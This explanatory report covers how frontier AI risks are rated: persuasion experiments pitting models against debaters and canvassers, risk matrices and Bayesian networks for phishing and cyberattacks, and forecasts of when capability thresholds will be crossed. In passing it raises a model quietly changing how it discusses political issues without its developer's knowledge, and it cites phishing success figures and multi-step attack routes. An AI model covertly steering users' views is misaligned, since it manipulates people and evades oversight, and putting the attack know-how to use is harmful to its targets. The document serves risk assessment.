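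Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in training compute made models about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. A compute threshold like the EU's would therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive a model is.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor chose one of them. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

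Instructions made a difference as well:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | From 8.3 to 10.6 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 points more |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 41% to 52% more |

The small effect of personal information is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to each individual. Conversations with the largest number of checkable claims tended to be the most persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. A persuasion score can therefore rise because a model has become less truthful, which is one reason to report accuracy alongside it.

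### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 study tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the human results for opinions, compared with a neutral chat:

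| Human persuaders | Preparation and experience | Change of opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

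The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI results from each experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

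AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. A persuasion rating should therefore specify the medium, because a model that is more persuasive than a skilled person in text may lose that advantage when both have to speak at the same pace.

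In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money, but less than twice as effective at changing opinions.

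Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation:

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

About 14% of AI's effect remained. If the same share of changed minds lasted in the invented campaign above, the cost would rise from $2 per changed mind to about $14 per lasting change. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

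### What level would these results earn?

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, the models are clearly past Medium, which requires them only to match a typical person. They moved opinion almost three times as far as random people did. The experiments don't show that they match a "country-wide change agent", who also has fame, allies and an audience. The models are even further from Critical. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. That is a large difference, but about half of the opponents didn't switch, and the experiment didn't ask anyone to act against their own interest.

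A strict assessor would therefore rate the models Medium, the level GPT-4o barely reached in 2024. A cautious one might rate them High because no test has ruled that level out. They would disagree mostly because the scale has a gap, with a champion debater falling somewhere between the descriptions of Medium and High.

Percentile scales give a much higher rating. The researchers estimated that fewer than one in 1,000 new persuaders from any of the groups in the first two experiments would outperform AI. On the *Levels of AGI* scale, this would support a narrow rating at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, at least for text conversations with strangers. This rating only ranks AI against human persuaders and doesn't measure how much influence it has.

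Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to apply. AI's lead was systematic, because it held for every issue and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. Whether the effect was substantial depends on when they measured it. But a £1 donation is not a high-stakes context, and the models mostly tried to persuade people with information rather than manipulation. The results alone don't show that any of the models crossed the threshold, but they give little reason to assume that a model would fall short of it for lack of persuasive skill.

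A cost-effectiveness threshold gives opposite impressions depending on which costs count. The debaters' basic pay was £30 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the typical length, cost £7. If an AI conversation costs 10 pence, a figure assumed here for illustration, the comparison looks like this:

| | Elite debater | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the persuader | £7.00 | £0.10 |
| Cost per point of opinion change | 84p | 0.8p |
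| Cost including £2.80 to pay the listener | £9.80 | £2.90 |
| Cost per point, including the listener | £1.18 | 22p |

AI is more than 100 times cheaper per point if only the persuader's cost counts, but about five times cheaper if the listener's pay, about £12 an hour in the study, is included. Real campaigns don't usually pay their audience, but they still have to spend something to get people's attention, and AI doesn't necessarily reduce that cost.

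### From the laboratory to real influence

Laboratory results probably overstate what a single campaign could achieve with AI. Participants had signed up for a study and talked for about 14 minutes, whereas most people ignore political messages from strangers. Nobody argued the other side afterwards. A campaign's effect also depends on how many people it reaches, and audience size usually varies far more than persuasiveness. A model that changes 13 minds in every 100 but reaches only 10,000 people changes 1,300 minds. A dull advertisement that changes one mind in every 1,000 but reaches 10 million people changes 10,000.

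The experiments may also exaggerate AI's lead over people. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, although real campaigners can do both. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do much better.

Other features of the experiments could make the results too low. Most participants had a single conversation with a model on each issue, but someone who uses a chatbot every day might hear the same view many times. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers in 2026 also relied on instructions rather than training the models specifically to persuade, which their 2025 study had shown was possible.

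Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A malicious user who doesn't care about the truth would therefore have more persuasive claims to choose from than an honest one.

Reaching people is a much smaller obstacle for the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week, including about politics, without being paid to. The laboratory figures probably overstate the effect an outside group would have by messaging strangers once. They could understate the effect of a developer quietly changing how its chatbot discusses an issue, or of a model doing so without its developer's knowledge.

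## Combining capability ratings with access, actors and harm

As the persuasion results suggest, a capability level alone does not determine a risk. An assessor also has to consider who can use the model, what they can already do, what they want, and how much harm would follow. Assessors who agree on all of these facts can still reach different conclusions about the risk if they combine them differently.

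### Required capabilities and alternative routes

An attack that needs several skills fails if one is missing. For such a threat, an assessor can compare each of an AI model's capability levels with the minimum that the threat model requires. The weakest required capability then determines the result, just as the least mature part determines a system's TRL.

Most harms can be caused in more than one way, though. Under Irregular's rule, a model poses a risk if it meets every requirement in any one set of capabilities sufficient to cause the harm. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to this threat. The risk rises sharply if the model also has basic skill in exploiting flaws and in lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

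In the invented example below, an attacker can steal a company's data by either of two routes:

| Capability | Model's level | Route A requires | Route B requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | 3 | Nothing |
| Finding software flaws | 3 | Nothing | 4 |
| Lateral movement | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The model falls one level short on each route. If the next version reaches level 4 in finding flaws, route B opens. Further progress in phishing would raise the model's average level but would not open any route. The rule works with ordinal scales because it only compares a level with a requirement on the same scale, so renumbering the scale changes both and leaves the result the same.

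Users can supply skills that the model lacks. For example, an experienced intruder who can do the lateral movement themselves could already follow route A using this model's phishing emails. An assessor therefore needs a separate list of requirements for each type of user.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) accordingly assesses biological risks by looking at capabilities, the people who might misuse them and the conditions they work in. One of the groups it describes has hundreds of researchers with PhD-level skills and good but not state-of-the-art facilities, so it needs much less help from a model than a novice does. The assessment leaves out some capabilities, including language models' use of biological tools, because no standardised benchmarks exist for them. An assessor who applies Irregular's rule to an incomplete list will miss every route that depends on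 an omitted capability.

Intentions are harder to assess than skills. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that cases of actual misuse can show what malicious users want, but the known cases may be unrepresentative because these users try to stay hidden.

### Tables of levels

An assessor can also write down every combination of two ratings and decide what each one means. This invented table combines capability with a short version of the availability rating:

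| | Selected partners | Public service with controls | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Green | Green | Green |
| **Medium capability** | Green | Amber | Amber |
| **High capability** | Amber | Amber | Red |

Such a table involves no arithmetic, so it is safe to use with ordinal levels. Its makers have to defend nine separate judgements, and critics can point to the cell they disagree with. But the work grows quickly, since three ratings with five levels each produce 125 combinations.

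*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI into tiers by capability, accessibility and the possible consequences of the biological function involved. Data analysis is in the Low tier. AI agents that carry out laboratory work are in the High tier because their risk grows with their autonomy, regardless of how sophisticated any single output is. A tier also depends on context, since the same capability can be used for ordinary drug research or a serious attempt at misuse. A published tier should therefore specify the use and the user, just as a TRL should specify the task.

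### The biological tools index

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated real tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). These tools are specialised programs for jobs such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will mutate. The researchers defined eight categories of tool and found 1,131 examples. They narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then to 57 chosen to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

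Each of the 57 tools received a composite score. It combines the tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability, so a powerful tool that few people can get may score differently from an equally powerful one that anyone can download. The score places each tool in one of three groups:

| Colour | Recommendation | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Take action | 13 | 23% |
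| Amber | Consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Green | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 23% applies only to the finalists. If none of the other tools would have received a red rating, the share among all 1,131 tools would be about 1%.

More than 60% of the red tools are open source, according to Zakaria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 61.5%, which would be 8 of the 13, for a study whose other figures match the index. This is alarming because nobody can withdraw open-source tools once they are released. But availability helps determine which tools are rated red, so the figure doesn't show that dangerous tools are more likely than others to be open. The same report cites another study that found only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

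Neither Zakaria nor RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a summary of the index and its planned successor, explains how the composite score weights capability and availability, so readers can't tell from them whether a particular red rating came mainly from capability or from availability. The distinction matters when choosing a response, because restricting access helps little with a tool that is already public.

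The index also doesn't name the 57 finalists. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a precaution, since a list of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to misuse them. The precaution makes sense, but it prevents most outsiders from checking the ratings.

Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a tool. The recommendations for future assessments include threat modelling and cost–benefit analysis. Zakaria also warns that fixed categories miss risks that arise when technologies combine. For example, connecting an amber-rated design tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and reason could lower the barriers to misuse, and the combination might warrant a red rating.

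The ratings can also go out of date quickly. Most of the finalists appeared in the 18 months before the research, and RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. Its planned observatory will use a language model to screen descriptions of new tools before experts review them. Developers will also get a calculator for rating their own tools, though RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

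### Why multiplying levels fails

Risk managers often multiply a score for one factor by a score for another. The method looks objective, but with ordinal levels the result can depend on nothing more than the labels. Suppose that a scale for capability has four levels and that two tools have these ratings:

| | Capability | Access | Product | Product if the top capability level is called 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
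| Tool A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Tool B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Tool B ranks first with the original numbers. Renaming the top capability level from 4 to 5 keeps the levels in the same order but puts tool A first with a score of 10, even though the actual risks are unchanged. If the assessors had set the threshold for red at 9, the new label alone would turn tool A red.

Adding the scores doesn't help, for the same reason that levels can't properly be averaged.

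Multiplication is valid when the numbers measure real quantities. Suppose tool A has 1,000 malicious users, of whom 2% would succeed, and tool B has 5,000, of whom 1% would succeed. Multiplying gives 20 successful users for tool A and 50 for tool B, so tool B is more dangerous by this measure. Counting the users in thousands would divide both products by 1,000 and leave the ranking unchanged.

Ordinal levels can still settle some comparisons. A tool that rates higher than another for both capability and access ranks above it under any sensible rule. Tools A and B each lead on one scale, so someone has to decide how much extra access outweighs one level of capability. A table of levels makes that decision visible, whereas multiplying the levels fixes the trade-off without anyone deliberately choosing it.

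### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues, who criticised the companies' yes-or-no cyber thresholds, propose replacing levels with probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables (nodes) joined by arrows. Each node has several possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second.

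Their phishing case starts from a sample threshold. A model crosses it if AI changes attackers' methods so much that defences can't keep up, or if it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats defenders face. They divide these methods into six areas, including reconnaissance, credential theft and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). They place phishing under social engineering and break it down into variables such as the AI's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, the detection rate and how fast defenders adapt.

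The probabilities can come from several kinds of evidence:

| Variable | Possible sources | A finding in the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised messages | Capability evaluations and reports on current attacks | An automated system got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing |
| Automation | Tests of planning and tool use, and black-market prices | A model took 29 seconds on average to build a basic phishing page |
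| Volume of attacks | Historical counts | 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020 |
| Defence | Tests of detection tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms |

Several of these findings come from old models, and some are weak evidence for the variable they support. For example, the number of attacks quadrupled in five years, but AI may account for only part of the rise.

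Where data are scarce, experts fill the gaps. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of observations, whose size depends on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert estimates a 30% success rate with a weight of 10 observations. This counts as 3 successes in 10 attempts. If researchers later observe 20 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is

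(3 + 20) / (10 + 40) = 46%.

The expert's guess matters less as the real evidence grows.

### What the network outputs

The network's main output is a set of probabilities for the threshold, for example for the states "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". A much smaller network with invented numbers can show how it works. It has two causes. There is a 60% chance that a model writes phishing emails at expert level, and independently a 70% chance that spam filters keep up. The chance of a sharp rise in successful phishing depends on both:

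| | Filters keep up | Filters fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert-level emails** | 30% | 80% |
| **Weaker emails** | 10% | 30% |

To get the overall probability, the network weights each cell by the chance of that combination:

(0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.334.

The chance of a sharp rise is therefore about 33%. Learning whether the model writes emails at expert level would change that figure to 45% if it does and 16% if it doesn't. Learning whether the filters keep up would change it to 22% if they do and 60% if they don't. Because the second gap is wider, studying the filters is more useful in this example than testing the model again.

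The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If successful phishing rises sharply, the probability that the filters fell behind goes from 30% to 54%. A composite score can't provide this diagnosis because it doesn't represent how one factor affects another.

The structure of the network is itself a judgement, and Jackson and colleagues say it needs regular review along with the numbers. They also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products. Even a perfect network would only estimate the risk, and society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

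### From attack steps to expected losses

Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a quantitative model of cyber risk from expert estimates. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model adapts MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to AI misuse and represents uncertainty with a Bayesian network.

A model that divides an attack into steps can turn a change in capability into a change in expected harm. In a simple invented case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each attempt has four steps, and each success costs the victim $1 million. If the chances of completing the steps are 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, the expected annual loss is

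1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million = $20 million.

If AI raises the chance of completing the last step by 20 percentage points, to 40%, the loss doubles to $40 million. The same 20-point increase in the first step raises the loss only to $28 million. A capability evaluation that reports an average improvement across all steps would not show this difference.

A model in which each step can only succeed or fail omits partial successes, such as an intruder stealing half the files before someone notices. It can also miss interactions between steps. For example, an AI system that works faster at one step may give defenders less time to respond at the next. Jackson and colleagues note that Barrett and colleagues discuss the limits of such simplifications.

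### False precision and hidden guesses

Critics of these models object that a figure such as "2% a year" looks like a measurement even if experts invented every input. Errors in the inputs also compound. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, and the top of each one's plausible range is ten times the bottom. The result is then 1,000 times higher with all three at the top than with all three at the bottom. Independent errors partly cancel out, but if they are lognormal, the top of the result's plausible range is still about 54 times the bottom.

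Jackson and colleagues accept that data on AI cyber risks are often unavailable and that experts disagree about how severe some threats are. They want assessors to treat the results as plausible ranges rather than observed frequencies.

Defenders of probability models reply that rating levels rely on the same guesses without stating them. An assessor who marks a tool amber has also judged how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. Two experts may agree on "medium" when one means a 2% chance and the other means 20%, a difference they would discover if they wrote down numbers.

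This reply is right about levels, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate. How much their inaccuracy matters depends on the decision. Suppose safeguards are justified once the probability of a dangerous capability exceeds 2%. If the experts' range is 5% to 50%, the estimate is very imprecise, but safeguards are justified at every value in it. A range of 0.5% to 27% doesn't settle the question because it spans the 2% threshold, and publishing only its midpoint would hide that. The objection is therefore strongest against single figures near a cut-off.

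Building a good probability model also takes time that a developer may not have before a release. Experts at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* favoured "if–then" thresholds based on specific, measurable indicators, so that safeguards can start even when quantifying the full risk is impractical. Researchers can combine the two methods by using a probability model to decide where a threshold belongs, so that a developer can then act on a test result without recalculating the whole risk for each new AI model.

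## Measuring the distance to a threshold and forecasting when it will be crossed

A developer that has promised to add safeguards at a threshold needs time to build them, so it has to know how close its models are. "Close" can mean that a model is only a few levels below the threshold, that its score is slightly below the threshold score, that a model will cross the threshold soon, or that the model may well have crossed it already.

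These meanings can conflict. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests one model in two domains, each with a threshold score of 80. The cybersecurity scale has levels starting at 70, 75 and 80, while the biology scale has levels starting at 40 and 80.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Which looks closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 72 | 50 | |
| Levels below the threshold | 2 | 1 | Biology |
| Points below the threshold | 8 | 30 | Cybersecurity |
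| Time left at the recent pace | 16 months (0.5 points a month) | 3 months (10 points a month) | Biology |
| Chance that the model is already over | 25% | 1% | Cybersecurity |

The last row depends on how well the developer tested. Here its cybersecurity testers made little effort to elicit the model's full capabilities, so the true score could be much higher than 72. The developer should use that row to decide whether to switch on safeguards today, and should use the time left before the threshold is crossed to decide how soon to start building new ones.

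Estimating how long until a threshold is crossed requires a continuous measure that researchers can track across successive models. The main candidates are METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and perplexity.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon works like UK AISI's cyber time horizon, but with software tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, as Witkin describes in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method. The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near 100% for short tasks to near zero for long ones. One way to write it is

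success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *k* of 0.85, for example, the 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours.

Those values are close to METR's best results in May 2026, which were at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low standard and doesn't measure reliability. The 80% horizon partly addresses this objection, though an attacker who can easily retry may not need even a 50% success rate.

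*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model failed too few tasks for METR to estimate the upper limit precisely. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, which is almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 4.2 months.

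The human completion times are uncertain too. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26.

Increasing the horizon by the same factor may also not be equally hard for a model at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption held fairly well outside that range, which makes it safer to extrapolate from a horizon of three hours than from one of three minutes.

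### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more than software. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a* for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

fits the published results as closely as possible. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50% and a model at 150 should score 73%. Models that took different benchmarks can share a scale as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. When one benchmark becomes too easy, a harder one can take over without resetting the scale.

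A difference in points can be converted into time if the pace of progress is known. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose by about 10 points a year. At that pace, a threshold 10 points above the best model's score would be a year away, or six months away at double the pace.

The estimated rate of progress depends on which models researchers include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models shows a clear acceleration, to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Outsiders who measure from the best public model will therefore tend to overestimate the distance to a threshold.

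The index also has no natural cutoff above which models are dangerous. Two models with the same score can differ in their biology or cybersecurity abilities, so setting a limit of, say, 170 would require separate evidence about what models with that score can do.

### Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that doesn't rely on tasks at all. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, testers record the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculate

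log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

If a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10% to three correct tokens, its log-perplexity would be about 1.07. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

OpenAI tests its models before the training that turns them into assistants, using a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of the training data. The table adds the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each score implies if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

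| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

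Pachocki argues that benchmarks go out of date, while perplexity has stayed useful since GPT-2. He also expects that AI could begin rapidly improving pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures, as soon as 2027. A limit on perplexity would apply no matter how much of that research AI had done. Under his plan, developers would stop at a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

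PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the plan doesn't specify a milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### What perplexity leaves out

OpenAI admits four weaknesses. The first is that developers use different test texts and training data. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens averaging 4 bytes, and another has 0.65 with tokens averaging 3 bytes. The second model is the worse predictor, because its score per byte is about 0.22 against 0.20 for the first, even though its score per token is lower.

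Microsoft has shown a way around this. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models use the same tokens, so their scores are comparable. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte for other companies. Developers would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

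The second weakness is that a perplexity limit isn't based on a threat model, because perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. A model could also get better at predicting code without getting better at, say, planning laboratory work. OpenAI knows which abilities appeared at 0.91 and 0.76 only because it checked afterwards, and it can't predict what will appear at 0.70.

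Third, the score ignores gains after pretraining, such as learning to reason at length, which is the most serious problem with using perplexity as a distance. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. Yet by METR's estimates, the 50% time horizon rose about 90-fold between them, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor, because some of the text is unpredictable even in principle. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30. OpenAI expects small gains near the floor to bring large leaps in intelligence, so a slightly lower score could reflect a far more capable model.

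Other replies were mostly favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact, which Zvi doubts but can't rule out because the test sample is small. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, though he suspects that securities rules following Anthropic's stock-market listing might prevent it from publishing before 14 December.

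Perplexity would work best alongside capability evaluations. It can reveal that a new base model is much more capable than earlier ones before anyone has tuned it or written suitable tests, and that would be a good reason to test the model thoroughly. However, a nearly unchanged perplexity score doesn't show that a model is safe.

### A forecast for an eight-hour horizon

If a horizon doubles every *D* months, the time until it reaches a chosen mark is

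months = *D* × log₂(mark / current horizon).

If the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours, a working day, at 80% success, then METR's best result as of May 2026, 3 hours 6 minutes, was log₂(8/3.1), or 1.37, doublings short of it. At the recent doubling time of 4.2 months, models would reach the threshold in 5.7 months, around the end of October 2026. At METR's 2019 to 2025 trend of one doubling about every 7 months, they would reach it in 9.6 months, in late February 2027.

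In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert did not put the odds at 50% until 2030. Even if that means the start of 2030, it implies a doubling time of about 32 months from May 2026, far longer than in either trend.

Experts do have a reason to expect some slowing. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth has been unusually fast because developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that it will slow once this takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer that uses 5% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold within the same budget, but one that already uses half can only double it.

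Measurement error could mean the threshold was further away than it appeared. If the true 80% horizon in May was one hour rather than three, eight hours was three doublings away, and a 7-month doubling time would put the crossing in early 2028. That is still about two years earlier than the experts forecast. Some of them may have started from an older, shorter horizon or distrusted the exponential trend.

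METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This fits the faster forecast better than the experts' forecast, but it doesn't by itself show that the 80% horizon has passed eight hours.

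Models did worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Real work shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
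|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are rising quickly but are still far below 80%. For the longer tasks, the odds of success rose 3.6-fold in seven months and would have to rise another 7.4-fold for the success rate to reach 80%. At the same pace, that would take about 11 months, until September 2027. This trend is weak because it rests on two data points, but the calculation shows how much the date depends on whether "an eight-hour task" means an item in METR's suite or a real job at OpenAI.

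The kind of job also matters. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He concludes that forecasters should rely on such real-world data instead. That is sensible for forecasts of how much research AI will take over. For a cyber threshold, automatically scored tests may be a better guide, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

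### How wide a safety margin must be

Uncertain forecasts are one reason to set an alert below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does. The alert has to be low enough that capabilities won't reach the threshold during the longest possible gap between tests plus the time needed to put safeguards in place.

Developers have used both compute and time to decide when to test models again. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning progress.

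A rule that requires tests after a set increase in effective compute makes them more frequent when compute grows faster. A fourfold increase takes about seven months if effective compute rises tenfold a year, and about five months if it rises thirtyfold. But new tools or reasoning methods can improve a model without another large training run, so developers also need a limit on the time between tests.

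For a measure that grows exponentially, the margin is a multiple rather than a fixed number of points. If *T* is the number of months between tests and *S* the number needed to prepare safeguards, then

alert level = threshold / 2^((*T* + *S*)/*D*).

Suppose that the threshold is an 80% horizon of eight hours, the developer tests every six months and the safeguards take three months:

| Doubling time | Margin | Alert level |
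|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| 4.2 months | 4.4-fold | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 2.1 months | 19.5-fold | 25 minutes |

METR's best result in May, 3 hours 6 minutes, would have been just under the first alert and well over the second. A developer that relied on the older trend could have waited six months for its next test. If the newer trend was right, the best models would have crossed the threshold before that test.

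The alert also needs a further margin for measurement error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon was 2.3 times its best estimate. If the 80% horizon were equally uncertain, an alert set for 1 hour 49 minutes should go off when the best estimate reaches about 47 minutes. That figure could need to be even lower if outsiders can elicit better performance from the model than evaluators did.

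With a margin this wide, an alert at 25 minutes would go off for many models that are far from dangerous, and staff may learn to ignore it. It is usually better to test every month instead of every six months. With a doubling time of 2.1 months, this cuts the required margin from 19.5-fold to 3.7-fold, and preparing the safeguards in advance cuts it further.

### How forecasts of thresholds have turned out

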